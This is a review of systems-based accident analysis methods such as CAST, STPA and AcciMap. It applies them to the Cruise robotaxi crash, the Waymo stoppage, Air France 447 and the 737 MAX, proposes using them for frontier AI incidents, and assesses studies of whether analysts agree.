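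Cruise hired Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and two GM companies.

| | Exponent | Quinn Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why the robotaxi hit the pedestrian and then moved | What Cruise knew, when, and what it disclosed |
| Evidence | The car's data and videos, an inspection of the car, Cruise's documents and talks with its engineers | More than 205,000 documents and 88 interviews with current or former staff and contractors |
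| Main finding | The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators |
| Outside its scope | Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology | The safety of the cars and of Cruise's safety processes |

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the same day and shown it to city officials. But notes from the meeting held to prepare for NHTSA record a company lawyer calling the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and there was evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed it. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, although the main dispute was over what the DMV saw. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which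 video had played. The finding is a fair statement of what the evidence proves, but it does not show that everyone at Cruise meant to be open.

Exponent wrote that the crash was too complex for a single root cause, but it did name one for the dragging, which was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. This explains what the software did, but not why Cruise let a car move after a collision without asking a human.

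Neither firm was responsible for answering that question. Exponent examined the software and Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct after the crash, so neither examined the managers and engineers who designed the collision response, or whoever decided that the cars were ready to run without safety drivers. Redactions in Exponent's published report also hide much of how the software chose its response.

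Public accounts of the incident have also been incomplete. Stanford CIS (2024), a blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, objects that the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which omits the Nissan, is as incomplete as Cruise's own first statement, which omitted the dragging.

### Koopman's safety lessons

Koopman used the same two reports to draw the engineering lessons that both firms had left out. The main ones are:

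- **Before the crash:** a car should not accelerate towards a pedestrian on the strength of a confident prediction that she will move, and it should treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to itself.
- **After the crash:** the car should know where every nearby pedestrian is, including underneath it, before it moves. A brief wait for remote staff is worth the delay to traffic.
- **Remote staff:** they should call the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did so, and a bystander made the call.
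- **The crisis team:** it should rehearse its plan. Cruise had one, but an employee said that staff had abandoned it as too laborious.
- **The fleet:** a company should stop its cars after a serious injury until it understands what happened.

Koopman also objects to the industry's term for the pull-over, "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and reaching one can be the most dangerous thing a car does.

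Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety driver in the car. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that a safety driver would have prevented the first impact. But noticing that the car has just run over somebody takes much less vigilance than watching the road, and a safety driver would very likely have kept the car still.

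The lessons are persuasive as engineering advice, but they rest on documents that Cruise paid for and partly redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show the company in the best possible light. The analysis also lists failures more than it explains them. Koopman can only suggest that the car moved off without waiting for help because Cruise was reacting to criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. This is plausible, but a CAST analyst would want to ask the designers whether it was true.

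### An illustration: feedback at three controllers

Nobody appears to have published a CAST or AcciMap analysis of this crash, and Koopman's papers are the nearest substitute. As an illustration, the table below applies CAST's questions to three controllers, using facts from the two commissioned reports. The responsibilities and some of the beliefs in it are inferences.

| Entry | Driving software | Cruise's crisis team and senior leaders | California DMV |
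|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Keep the car still if a person may be under it | Find out what happened; stop the cars if they are unsafe; inform regulators | Allow driverless cars only while they are safe |
| Unsafe control action | Began to pull over | Kept the fleet running; did not tell the DMV about the dragging | Left the permit in force until 24 October |
| Process model | Side impact; car not yet in the outermost lane | At first, that the Nissan was to blame and the robotaxi had stopped at once | That the robotaxi had hit the pedestrian and stopped |
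| Missing or wrong feedback | Position based on one raised leg; wrong lane edge on the map; nothing that recognised a person under the car | No prompt account from remote staff or the contractor at the scene; a video that ended too early | A video that Cruise chose and that may have frozen; no spoken or written account of the dragging |
| Open question | Why did the design not require a human's approval to move? | Who classed the crash as minor, and on what information? | When did the DMV learn of the dragging, and from whom? |

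The software's mistake may have misled people higher in the control structure. Cruise's incident team first labelled the crash a minor collision and raised it to the most serious category almost two hours later. Quinn Emanuel attributes the description "minor collision" to remote assistance, but notes from the NHTSA preparation meeting, which Luu reproduces, suggest that it came from the car's collision detection. If so, people at two levels relied on an assessment that the software made from the position of a leg. A remote worker who had heard the bumps could have corrected it, but nobody from Cruise interviewed the remote staff until 10 October.

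Some feedback existed but did not reach staff promptly. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only after it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. The contractor at the scene had been told to bring the phone with the photographs to Cruise instead of posting the photographs in the usual channel, apparently to protect the pedestrian's privacy.

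Missing feedback explains less about the leaders' conduct later that day, because by then they knew about the dragging. Early that afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer said no because they thought the data did not justify a halt, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

Cruise's fleet went on running without drivers for another three weeks, although any car with the same software could have made the same mistake. The decision to keep it running had some basis, since this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But that record measures how seldom Cruise's cars hit people, and the teams were worried about what a car would do after hitting someone.

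The DMV depended on the company it regulated to report its own mistakes. NHTSA and the city's departments had the information on 3 October, and Forbes published a local politician's account of the dragging on 6 October. The DMV said only that it had learned of the movement from another agency, so an analyst can't tell how long the DMV was mistaken or whether it could have acted sooner.

Quinn Emanuel's recommendations include new leaders, better training, a smaller crisis team, and sign-off by a senior engineer and a lawyer on every crash report. These would improve what Cruise chose to tell regulators. A CAST analyst would probably add feedback that doesn't depend on the company's choice, such as automatically sending the DMV the complete recording after any injury and requiring the agencies to share what they receive. An equivalent rule for the software would keep a car where it is after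 it hits anything that might be a person, until a human releases it.

### The Waymo stoppage and a model of a whole fleet

In December 2025, a power cut and a disruption to wireless communications in San Francisco stopped Waymo robotaxis, which blocked traffic at several junctions. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) starts from this incident. Pimentel and Guska, who work for the consulting firm Omnex, presented their model at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026.

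In the model, a fleet operator directs remote operators, who advise the cars. All of this control passes over wireless links. On the road, the company can control only the cars. It can only watch the traffic lights, other vehicles and pedestrians, partly through the cars' cameras. The diagram has two versions, one with a single car and a single remote operator, and one with many of each, in which the cars also communicate with each other.

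Pimentel and Guska used STPA on this structure. They counted congestion and blocked emergency vehicles as losses alongside crashes and injured pedestrians, which extends the method from safety to keeping a service running. The unsafe control actions include a car driving too timidly and a remote operator reporting a green light when it is red. Scenarios that could lead to a loss include a power cut, a wireless failure, slow communications and overloaded remote operators.

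The model helps show how these scenarios can combine. A power cut darkens the traffic lights, so many cars may need help at once. If the wireless network is also failing, help is hardest to get when the most cars need it. An analyst who looked at one car and one operator would miss this, because the operator becomes overloaded only when the whole fleet has the same problem.

Pimentel and Guska's hazard analysis was prompted by an incident but does not explain it. It lists what could go wrong in any such fleet, without examining what Waymo's software, remote staff or managers did that day. A CAST analysis would need to establish what Waymo had designed its cars to do at a dark traffic light, how many cars requested help, how long they waited, and when managers decided to withdraw them.

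Some of the model is also too vague to test. It requires the power grid, the wireless links and the cars' perception to have "acceptable" reliability and speed without giving a figure, and it uses the word "timid" without specifying when a car should have moved. Pimentel and Guska propose that the cars negotiate among themselves how to clear a junction. They have not yet tested this, and their diagram has the cars negotiating over a wireless network, which may itself have failed.

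The stoppage also complicates Koopman's advice that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision, because a fleet that needs permission to move can stop when it loses contact with those staff. Pimentel and Guska would require fallback rules for when an expected reply does not arrive. At a dark traffic light, the fallback might be to treat the junction as an all-way stop and drive on carefully. After a collision with something that could be a person, the safe fallback is to stay put until somebody has looked under the car, even if it blocks the road. The software therefore has to distinguish between these situations, which Cruise's software failed to do in October 2023.

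## Studies of automated aircraft, ships and spacecraft

Pilots have supervised automation for decades longer than car drivers have, and fatal airliner crashes usually lead to long public investigations that give CAST analysts good material. Most of their published work on automation concerns crewed aircraft. A crew, like a safety driver, can take over when the automation fails. Drones and cargo spacecraft have no crew aboard, so any human help has to come over a radio link. Cruise's robotaxis also depended on a radio link for human help, and their remote staff could give the cars guidance but did not drive them.

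### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had partly blocked its pitot probes, the tubes it used to measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off because it no longer had reliable speeds, and the flight control software switched to a mode that did not prevent a stall. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, although the speed readings were wrong for only about the first minute.

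The investigation by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, covered regulation and training as well as events in the cockpit. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the BEA found that the safety authorities had known the probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them, and that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reports that the BEA also criticised the safety authorities for inspecting Air France less than its smaller rivals. The BEA made 25 recommendations.

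The crew's failure to recognise the stall is harder to explain, since the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Part of the explanation is that below a measured speed of 60 knots, the software treated its readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot pulled the nose up, the speed fell and the warning stopped. It started again when he correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose, so a pilot judging his actions by the alarm would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

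Leveson, Darren Straker and Shem Malmquist used CAST to identify systemic problems behind the crash in *Investigating Accidents in Highly Automated Systems* (2019), which is on MIT's list of STAMP research. The table below uses the facts above to illustrate the kind of entries a CAST analysis contains. It is not their analysis, and the human beliefs in it are inferences.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Feedback |
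|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control software | Handed over an aircraft with no stall protection | Speeds unreliable, which was correct | Readings from iced-up probes |
| Copilots | Held the nose up | Did not recognise a stall | A warning that stopped as the stall got worse; no display of the wing's angle to the air |
| Airbus | Designed a warning that fell silent at very low speeds | No crew would stay in a stall for so long without noticing | Little or no experience of such a stall in service |
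| Air France | Did not train copilots to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds | Existing training was enough | Earlier flights with iced probes had landed safely |
| Regulators | Did not make airlines replace the probes | Crews could cope with a short loss of speed readings | The same earlier flights |

The entry for Airbus comes from *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017), which concludes that the company's designers had apparently not imagined a crew failing to recognise a prolonged stall. It argues that as long as people are the last resort in an automated system, organisations have to keep them able to deal with rare emergencies. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* similarly describes a crew overloaded by a fairly simple failure for which they were badly prepared. Practice would probably have helped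 in the first minute, but it would not have changed the stall warning, which would still have returned when a crew in a deep stall responded correctly.

The BEA had already covered every level in the table, so CAST did not identify a regulator that the BEA had missed. CAST adds more in the last two columns. The regulators and Air France were learning from the same record, which was reassuring because every crew had coped, but it could not show how close any of those crews had come to losing control.

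### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after take-off. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the air became too steep. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

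Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, applied CAST to both crashes. The analysis covers what the crews believed and did, and what the aircraft's designers and safety assessors had believed years earlier. Rose mainly asked why a safety assessment that followed the industry's standards did not catch the problem.

Boeing's assessors recorded an assumption that crews would recognise continuous, unintended nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it. This relied on an unrecorded assumption that a false MCAS activation would always produce continuous movement. Each command moved the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and if pilots reversed it with the trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds before starting again. The checklist was for movement that "occurs continuously", so a pilot who reacted sensibly made the fault look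 less like a runaway stabiliser. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered MCAS in this way more than 20 times.

Rose traced the oversight to gaps in two standards, ARP4754 for developing aircraft and ARP4761 for assessing their safety. One gap is that the standards allow assessors to assume that crews follow documented procedures in foreseeable conditions. Assessors use the expected response to decide how severe a failure would be, and the severity determines how much protection the design needs. If they expect too much of the crew, they will accept a weaker design. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's reliance on one sensor had met all the certification requirements on the basis of such an assumption about the crew.

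The standards also tell assessors to record their assumptions for others to confirm or correct. But people list assumptions they have some doubt about, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody doubts. ARP4754 does require reviews of whether the requirements are correct, including whether they contain errors of fact. Rose objects that a reviewer who shares the designer's mistaken belief will find no error. The review includes no step-by-step method for challenging shared beliefs.

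Fault trees handled the sensor badly because MCAS worked as its designers intended, but on a false reading. Rose shows two fault trees from the aircraft's assessment. One gave a probability below one in a billion for undetectable bad input that would make the flight control computer trigger MCAS. In the other, a faulty sensor on the captain's side appears as a cause of misleading speed and altitude readings. The assessors seem to have regarded the sensor mainly as a cause of wrong instrument readings, which the pilots would sort out, although the same signal could also move the tail. Mistakes in maintenance and design are hard to include in such trees because nobody has a meaningful probability for them. A repair shop had calibrated the Lion Air sensor wrongly.

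The last gap is that the standards give little help with circular causes, such as sequences in which a correct action restarts the hazard. Here the pilot and the software were each reacting to the other. ARP4761 does include guidance to combine a failure with operational events, such as an aircraft leaving its normal range of speeds and angles, and to make sure the two are independent. Rose questions whether they were independent in this case, since a false MCAS command could itself push the aircraft out of that range.

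Rose claims that most official reports identified the wrong assumptions but did not systematically question the methods that had allowed them. That fairly describes the passages Rose quotes from the Indonesian investigators, the US House of Representatives committee and the review by several countries' regulators. It is less fair to the NTSB, which made recommendations in 2019 about the assumptions manufacturers make about pilots' responses during certification. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said there was a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. So the NTSB had identified the problem with assumptions about pilots five years before the CAST analysis. Rose adds the unwritten assumption, the circular causes and a direct link to the wording of the standards.

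The difference affects what gets fixed. FAA (2022), a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, how far it could move the stabiliser, the crews' response, and the message telling pilots that the sensors disagree. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. These changes make MCAS much safer, but they don't address unwritten assumptions in the design of the next aircraft.

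The months between the crashes also illustrate the danger of not checking whether a recommendation works. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as the checklist instructs, but could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

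Rose's MIT thesis of the same title, which Leveson supervised, also applies STPA to the same systems and finds that it could help close all four gaps. This is weak evidence, because an analyst who already knows how an aircraft crashed will find it easier to ask the right questions. In a better-designed 2022 comparison on MIT's list, independent expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to a system with real flaws unknown to them, and the STPA team anticipated causes that had otherwise come to light only after a costly incident. However, that was a hazard analysis in the process industry, not an explanation of an accident.

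### Ships, and systems with nobody aboard

There are fewer CAST studies of ships, and most are student theses. John Mackovjak's 2016 thesis at MIT analysed a collision involving an offshore supply vessel and compared CAST with root cause analysis. In the same year Blake Abrecht applied STPA to an offshore supply vessel's dynamic positioning system, which uses computer control to hold the ship in place without an anchor. In 2017 Paul Stukus applied both CAST and STPA to the integrated control system of a US Coast Guard buoy tender, and also made a comparison with root cause analysis. All three studies concern systems that a crew supervises, so they belong with the aircraft studies.

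Most of the work on MIT's list about systems with nobody aboard is meant to identify hazards in advance. It includes STPA studies of small drones at a US air force base and of an aircraft controlled by a neural network. Ryo Ujiie's 2016 thesis on an unmanned Japanese transfer vehicle, a type of cargo spacecraft, is listed under both STPA and CAST, but it is about designing the vehicle safely and does not help much with explaining an accident. A 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki covers Japan's planned semi-automatic high-speed trains, which will still have a driver. Its scenarios include an undetected passenger between the train and the platform doors, and spoken instructions that conflict with the signals, both of which can happen without anything breaking.

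AcciMap studies of accidents with drones, automated ships or automated trains also seem to be scarce, although the method itself is common. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of published applications, lists it among four systems methods that researchers have widely used since the turn of the century. Such studies are probably scarce because no public body writes the long report that an AcciMap analyst would usually work from when, for example, a drone crashes in a field and kills nobody.

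The nearest substitute is a 2020 study by Read and colleagues, summarised in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit automation. The study examined 16 investigation reports on aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. The reports came from US, Canadian and Australian investigators and covered January 1997 to June 2018. The main factors were the pilots' awareness of the situation, operating procedures, pilots' decisions, the design of the automation, and the airline's rules on using it.

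On the six-level AcciMap, awareness and decisions belong at the level of people's actions. Procedures and the airline's rules go one or two levels higher, while the design of the automation was the manufacturer's decision. None of the main factors is at the regulator or government level. This could mean that regulators seldom matter or, equally, that investigators seldom wrote about them, and a tally of finished reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

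### What carries over to road vehicles

Confusion about what the automation is doing carries over most directly to automated vehicles. *User Centered Design (VII)* traces it to the 1970s, when designers began by building what the technology allowed. Pilots ended up with many ways of making an aircraft climb or descend, including modes for vertical speed, flight path angle and a planned vertical route, and they sometimes select the wrong one. Manufacturers also added new warnings without properly combining them with the old ones. They have been slow to redesign cockpits because of concerns about compatibility, the cost of retraining pilots and the risk of delaying certification.

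Carmakers can change their software far more easily, so a bad design need not last for 40 years. But a driver may find that the car behaves differently from the day before, and nobody has to retrain drivers as airlines retrain pilots. Nagy (2023), in *Maintenance Check Flight Accidents*, gives a reason not to rely on trained crews either. Nagy found that the airline industry's response to accidents on flights after maintenance did not match the causes in the investigation reports, and argues that the industry has to recognise new hazards in highly automated airliners.

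Drivers also have much less time than pilots. The Air France crew had over four minutes and, at least at the beginning, could have worked out what was wrong. The Tesla driver at Delray Beach had about four seconds. A clearer display might help a crew save an aircraft, but it will often come too late for a driver, so the car's design has to prevent the confusion.

Flawed assumptions about people's responses are at least as common on the road. Uber delayed automatic braking for a second partly so that the safety driver could act, and Ford's cruise control ignored stopped cars because Ford assumed drivers would see them. Carmakers' equivalent of the severity rating that went wrong at Boeing is in ISO 26262, their main standard for the safety of electronic systems. Under it, they rate each hazard partly by how easily a driver could control the situation, and hazards that drivers can supposedly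 control get less protection. Rose's question about unwritten assumptions applies to that rating too. Engineers may record the assumption that the driver will brake without noticing that they are also assuming the driver will be able to tell that the car isn't braking.

Findings about certification that relies on the manufacturer are harder to transfer to automated vehicles. The FAA had to approve the MAX's design before the aircraft could fly, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking. In *Boeing 737 Max*, Stubblefield (2026) argues that regulators in highly technical industries fall behind in knowledge and resources, so oversight moves into the industry itself. In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. The MAX case, which is sometimes used to argue for aviation-style approval of automated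 vehicles, supports that argument only in part, because the FAA's approval process let MCAS through. Nobody outside Boeing seems to have understood MCAS well enough to question it.

An approved design can also be used in conditions outside its approval. In a 2025 study on MIT's list, Clementino Veras Neto, Rose and John Thomas applied CAST to a hypothetical Sikorsky S92A helicopter accident closely based on a real incident. The S92A is not certified to land on raised helidecks, but it works mainly offshore, under FAA exemptions. The researchers found unsafe decisions by flight crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA. The S92A's offshore use resembles the use of Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, except that the FAA had explicitly authorised the helicopter flights.

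The uncrewed systems offer fewer lessons because so few of their accidents have been analysed. They still depend on assumptions about people, now about remote staff instead of a pilot. The Cruise crash is better evidence about those assumptions than anything from drones or spacecraft.

### A proposal for incidents with AI models

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes applying these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The paper is mainly about STPA, but it suggests using CAST to investigate serious incidents. A company that had already done an STPA could begin a CAST quickly. The diagram from the STPA would also help people unfamiliar with the system understand what had happened while they were still trying to limit the harm. Mylius also proposes that companies share their loss scenarios with government bodies, which could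 use them to write and rehearse response plans.

As evidence for CAST, Mylius cites its use on NASA failures after launch, the 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. These cases show that analysts can apply the method to very different organisations, but not that the analyses prevented anything. None of the cases involves an AI model of this kind, and Mylius does not analyse an AI incident.

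A trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides better evidence. In 2021 Thomas and three commission employees reported on five sessions that introduced CAST to staff and managers. The staff learned the method and used it on nuclear events to find causes that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They judged it a suitable complement to their existing work, though the commission would have to invest in it. This is encouraging for an AI regulator that wants to learn CAST, but Thomas helped to develop these methods, and a nuclear regulator already has decades of reporting rules and engineers who know the equipment.

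The closest test inside a software company is of STPA. Mylius reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to find defects in a service, and that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement, again, was made with knowledge of which incidents had happened.

Mylius writes that frontier AI companies do not currently describe any structured method for finding hazards, so most of them probably have no STPA that an investigator could reuse to start quickly. The investigator would have to draw the control structure from scratch after the incident, while the company held most of the evidence.

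CAST's central question would also be difficult to put to the model. An engineer can say why releasing the model seemed safe, and a manager can say why nobody read the alerts. The model can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the action. The analysis would therefore be weaker on the model than on the people, but it might still be useful because people decide what the model may do and who watches it. A fair first test would be to give the records of one incident to a CAST team and an ordinary review team, then have engineers judge the recommendations without knowing which team wrote them.

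## Tests of whether analysts agree

An organisation usually pays for only one analysis of an accident, so it matters whether a second CAST team, given the same records, would write the same recommendations. Comparing a CAST team with an ordinary review team would not test this, because it would show only which team wrote the better recommendations. If the result depends mostly on who did the work, the organisation has paid for one person's opinion. The problem is worse for anyone adding up factors across many crashes, since a rise in "inadequate training" could simply be due to a change of analyst.

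The reliability ratings in the eight-method study by Stanton and colleagues rested on expert judgement. Only a few researchers have run actual tests.

### What the tests measure

To test reliability, researchers compare the results of several analysts given the same evidence (inter-rater reliability), or of one analyst given the same evidence twice, some weeks apart (intra-rater reliability). To test validity, they compare an analyst's result with a standard, which for accidents is usually an analysis by experts. There is no independent list of an accident's true causes, so the validity score measures how closely the analyst's result matches the experts'.

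A method must be reliable to be valid, because if two analysts put the same factor on different levels, at most one of them can match the expert's analysis. But analysts can also agree and be wrong. For example, ten people working from the car's video of the Tempe crash might all have wrongly recorded that the road was dark.

### A small agreement calculation

Suppose two analysts each place the same ten factors on an AcciMap with eight levels, and they choose the same level for six. The simplest score is 60 per cent agreement. This score does not correct for chance, and two people placing factors at random would agree on about one in eight.

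Signal detection theory gives a fuller measure of agreement. It treats the first analyst's answers as a prediction of the second's and sorts all 80 possible placements (ten factors on eight levels) into four groups.

| Group | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (H) | Both analysts chose this level for the factor | 6 |
| Misses (M) | Only the second analyst chose it | 4 |
| False alarms (FA) | Only the first analyst chose it | 4 |
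| Correct rejections (CR) | Neither chose it | 66 |

The hit rate is H / (H + M), or 6/10 = 0.60. The false alarm rate is FA / (FA + CR), or 4/70 = 0.06. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four groups:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

Here the score is (6 × 66 − 4 × 4) / √(10 × 10 × 70 × 70) = 380/700 = 0.54. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. The two analysts agree on 72 of the 80 placements, or 90 per cent, but that figure is high mainly because both left most levels empty.

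Agreement on links is harder to score. Ten factors allow 90 arrows. If the first analyst draws eight, the second draws twelve, and four are the same, the hit rate is 0.33 when the first analyst's map is used to predict the second's and 0.50 the other way round. The correlation is 0.34 in both directions. Dividing the four shared links by the 16 that either analyst drew gives 25 per cent. Because the same two maps can produce all these figures, percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

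### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

The most detailed test used an automated-vehicle crash. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners and researchers in Queensland, Australia, analysed the Tempe crash using AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet in October 2020 and again four weeks later. For each method, they received some training, practised in groups for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions.

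Most participants were new to the methods. Eight rated their expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, two rated their expertise in CAST that way, and none did for AcciNet. Twenty-two had little or no expertise in road safety. To compare analysts, the researchers used the second set of results from ten participants with substantial experience in safety work.

To isolate the effect of the methods, the researchers gave everyone a list of factors. Participants first assigned each factor to a place in the system. They then drew the causal links in AcciMap and classified each factor by type of failure in CAST and AcciNet.

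| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors supplied | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| Places to put them | 8 levels | 14 control and feedback channels | 19 tasks |
| **Agreement with other analysts** | | | |
| Hit rate, placing factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate, linking or classifying | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Overall correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| **Agreement with oneself four weeks earlier** | | | |
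| Hit rate, placing factors | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Hit rate, linking or classifying | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Overall correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The figures for agreement between analysts are medians, and those for analysts' agreement with themselves are means. None of the hit rates reached 0.8, the researchers' threshold for acceptable agreement.

Analysts agreed least on AcciMap's links. Typically, only about a quarter of the links that one analyst drew also appeared on another's map. Analysts were little more consistent with their own earlier work, and only four of the 30 reached moderate to high agreement with the links they had drawn a month before. This is a serious weakness because the links connect a manager's decision to the crash.

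CAST had a significantly higher correlation between analysts than the other two methods, so the researchers suggest that practitioners consider it, especially if they work alone or in small teams. This is weaker support for CAST than it seems, because CAST and AcciMap scored almost the same when participants were placing factors. Nearly all of the gap comes from the second step, in which AcciMap users had to pick out links among 37 factors while CAST users chose a category for each of 17, and analysts agree more easily when they choose from a short list.

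The CAST exercise also left out most of what makes CAST distinctive. Participants received a finished control structure and did not have to work out what each controller believed or why its actions seemed right at the time. Analysts would probably agree less on those judgments because they depend heavily on inference. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn the control structure themselves.

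The study also counted each of the 45 pairs among its ten participants twice, once in each direction, and treated the result as 90 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because the same ten people appear throughout. The difference between the methods may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) implies.

Because the analysts were given the factors, the scores also do not depend on whether those factors were true. The study cites the NTSB's preliminary report on Tempe, as Stanton and colleagues did. If its list of factors repeated their mistake about street lighting, two analysts who put "no street lighting" on the same level would have counted as agreeing.

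*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, an earlier study by Adam Hulme and four colleagues, used the same procedures to compare participants' results with an expert analysis. AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet did about equally well, and their results had weak to moderate correlations with the expert analysis, which the team judged unsatisfactory. So although analysts using CAST agreed with each other more, their results were not noticeably closer to the experts'.

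### Analyses of the same accident

The workshops supplied the factors, so they could not test whether analysts agree when deciding what the factors are, the step at which they have the most freedom. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) covered that step by comparing four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 per cent of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38 per cent.

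The comparison has only one pair of analyses for each method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people who used it. The scoring also involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded factors are the same. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), a conference version, gives figures of 61 and 31 per cent, apparently for the same four analyses. STAMP scored higher both times, but a method's score can evidently change by several points when the same researchers repeat the scoring.

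The overlap between the two methods' results was as low as 8 per cent. Filho and colleagues call this a measure of validity, but neither method's results are a standard for judging the other's. An AcciMap records decisions, events and conditions, while a STAMP analysis also records beliefs and missing feedback, so some difference is expected. The low overlap suggests that the choice of method affects the content of an analysis at least as much as the choice of analyst.

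In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by using them to analyse the drowning of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. A different analyst used each method, so any difference between the results could have come from the method or the analyst.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, applied three accident models to the derailment of a train near Grayrigg in Cumbria on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points whose fastenings had come loose. Five days earlier, a local manager who had offered to check that stretch of track forgot to check the points, and nobody noticed the omission at a meeting the next day. Underwood analysed the accident with STAMP and with an Australian investigators'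 model based on the Swiss Cheese Model, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. Both worked from the official report.

The analysts then exchanged their results and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. This is a sensible way to improve an analysis, but it removes the disagreements that a reliability test would count. In an evaluation they describe as subjective, they rated the reliability of STAMP and the Australian model as moderate and that of AcciMap as low, mainly because the original AcciMap instructions give little guidance on how to apply the method.

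Their account of the work is more useful than the ratings because it shows where analysts are likely to disagree. In the STAMP analysis, it was sometimes hard to distinguish the reason for an unsafe decision from its context. The official report often did not specify which part of Network Rail, the company that runs the track, had contributed, so Waterson could not be sure which AcciMap level a management decision belonged on. Some factors also did not fit neatly into any of the Australian model's levels. The STAMP analysis took about twice as long as either of the others.

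The same difficulty would arise with the Uber crash. The NTSB attributes several shortcomings to "Uber's self-driving unit", and one analyst might put them under company management and another under operational management. They would disagree only because the NTSB does not identify who made the decisions behind those shortcomings.

### Whether guidelines and lists of factors help

To test whether better instructions would make analysts agree, Branford had several people independently analyse one accident with the new AcciMap guidelines. Their maps had similarities, but each differed from the others and from the maps that AcciMap experts had drawn. Vague instructions may therefore not be the main reason analysts disagree.

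Branford then sorted the differences into three groups. The first did not affect the meaning of the map or the actions people would take in response. The second did, but better guidelines could probably remove these differences. The third also mattered but was arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis require personal judgement and people interpret evidence differently.

The trial by Igene and colleagues with Scottish health service staff gave a similar result. Three teams analysed the same hospital error using Branford's guidelines and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They identified factors at the scene more consistently than organisational factors. This is a problem for AcciMap because its main advantage is that it includes the organisations behind an accident.

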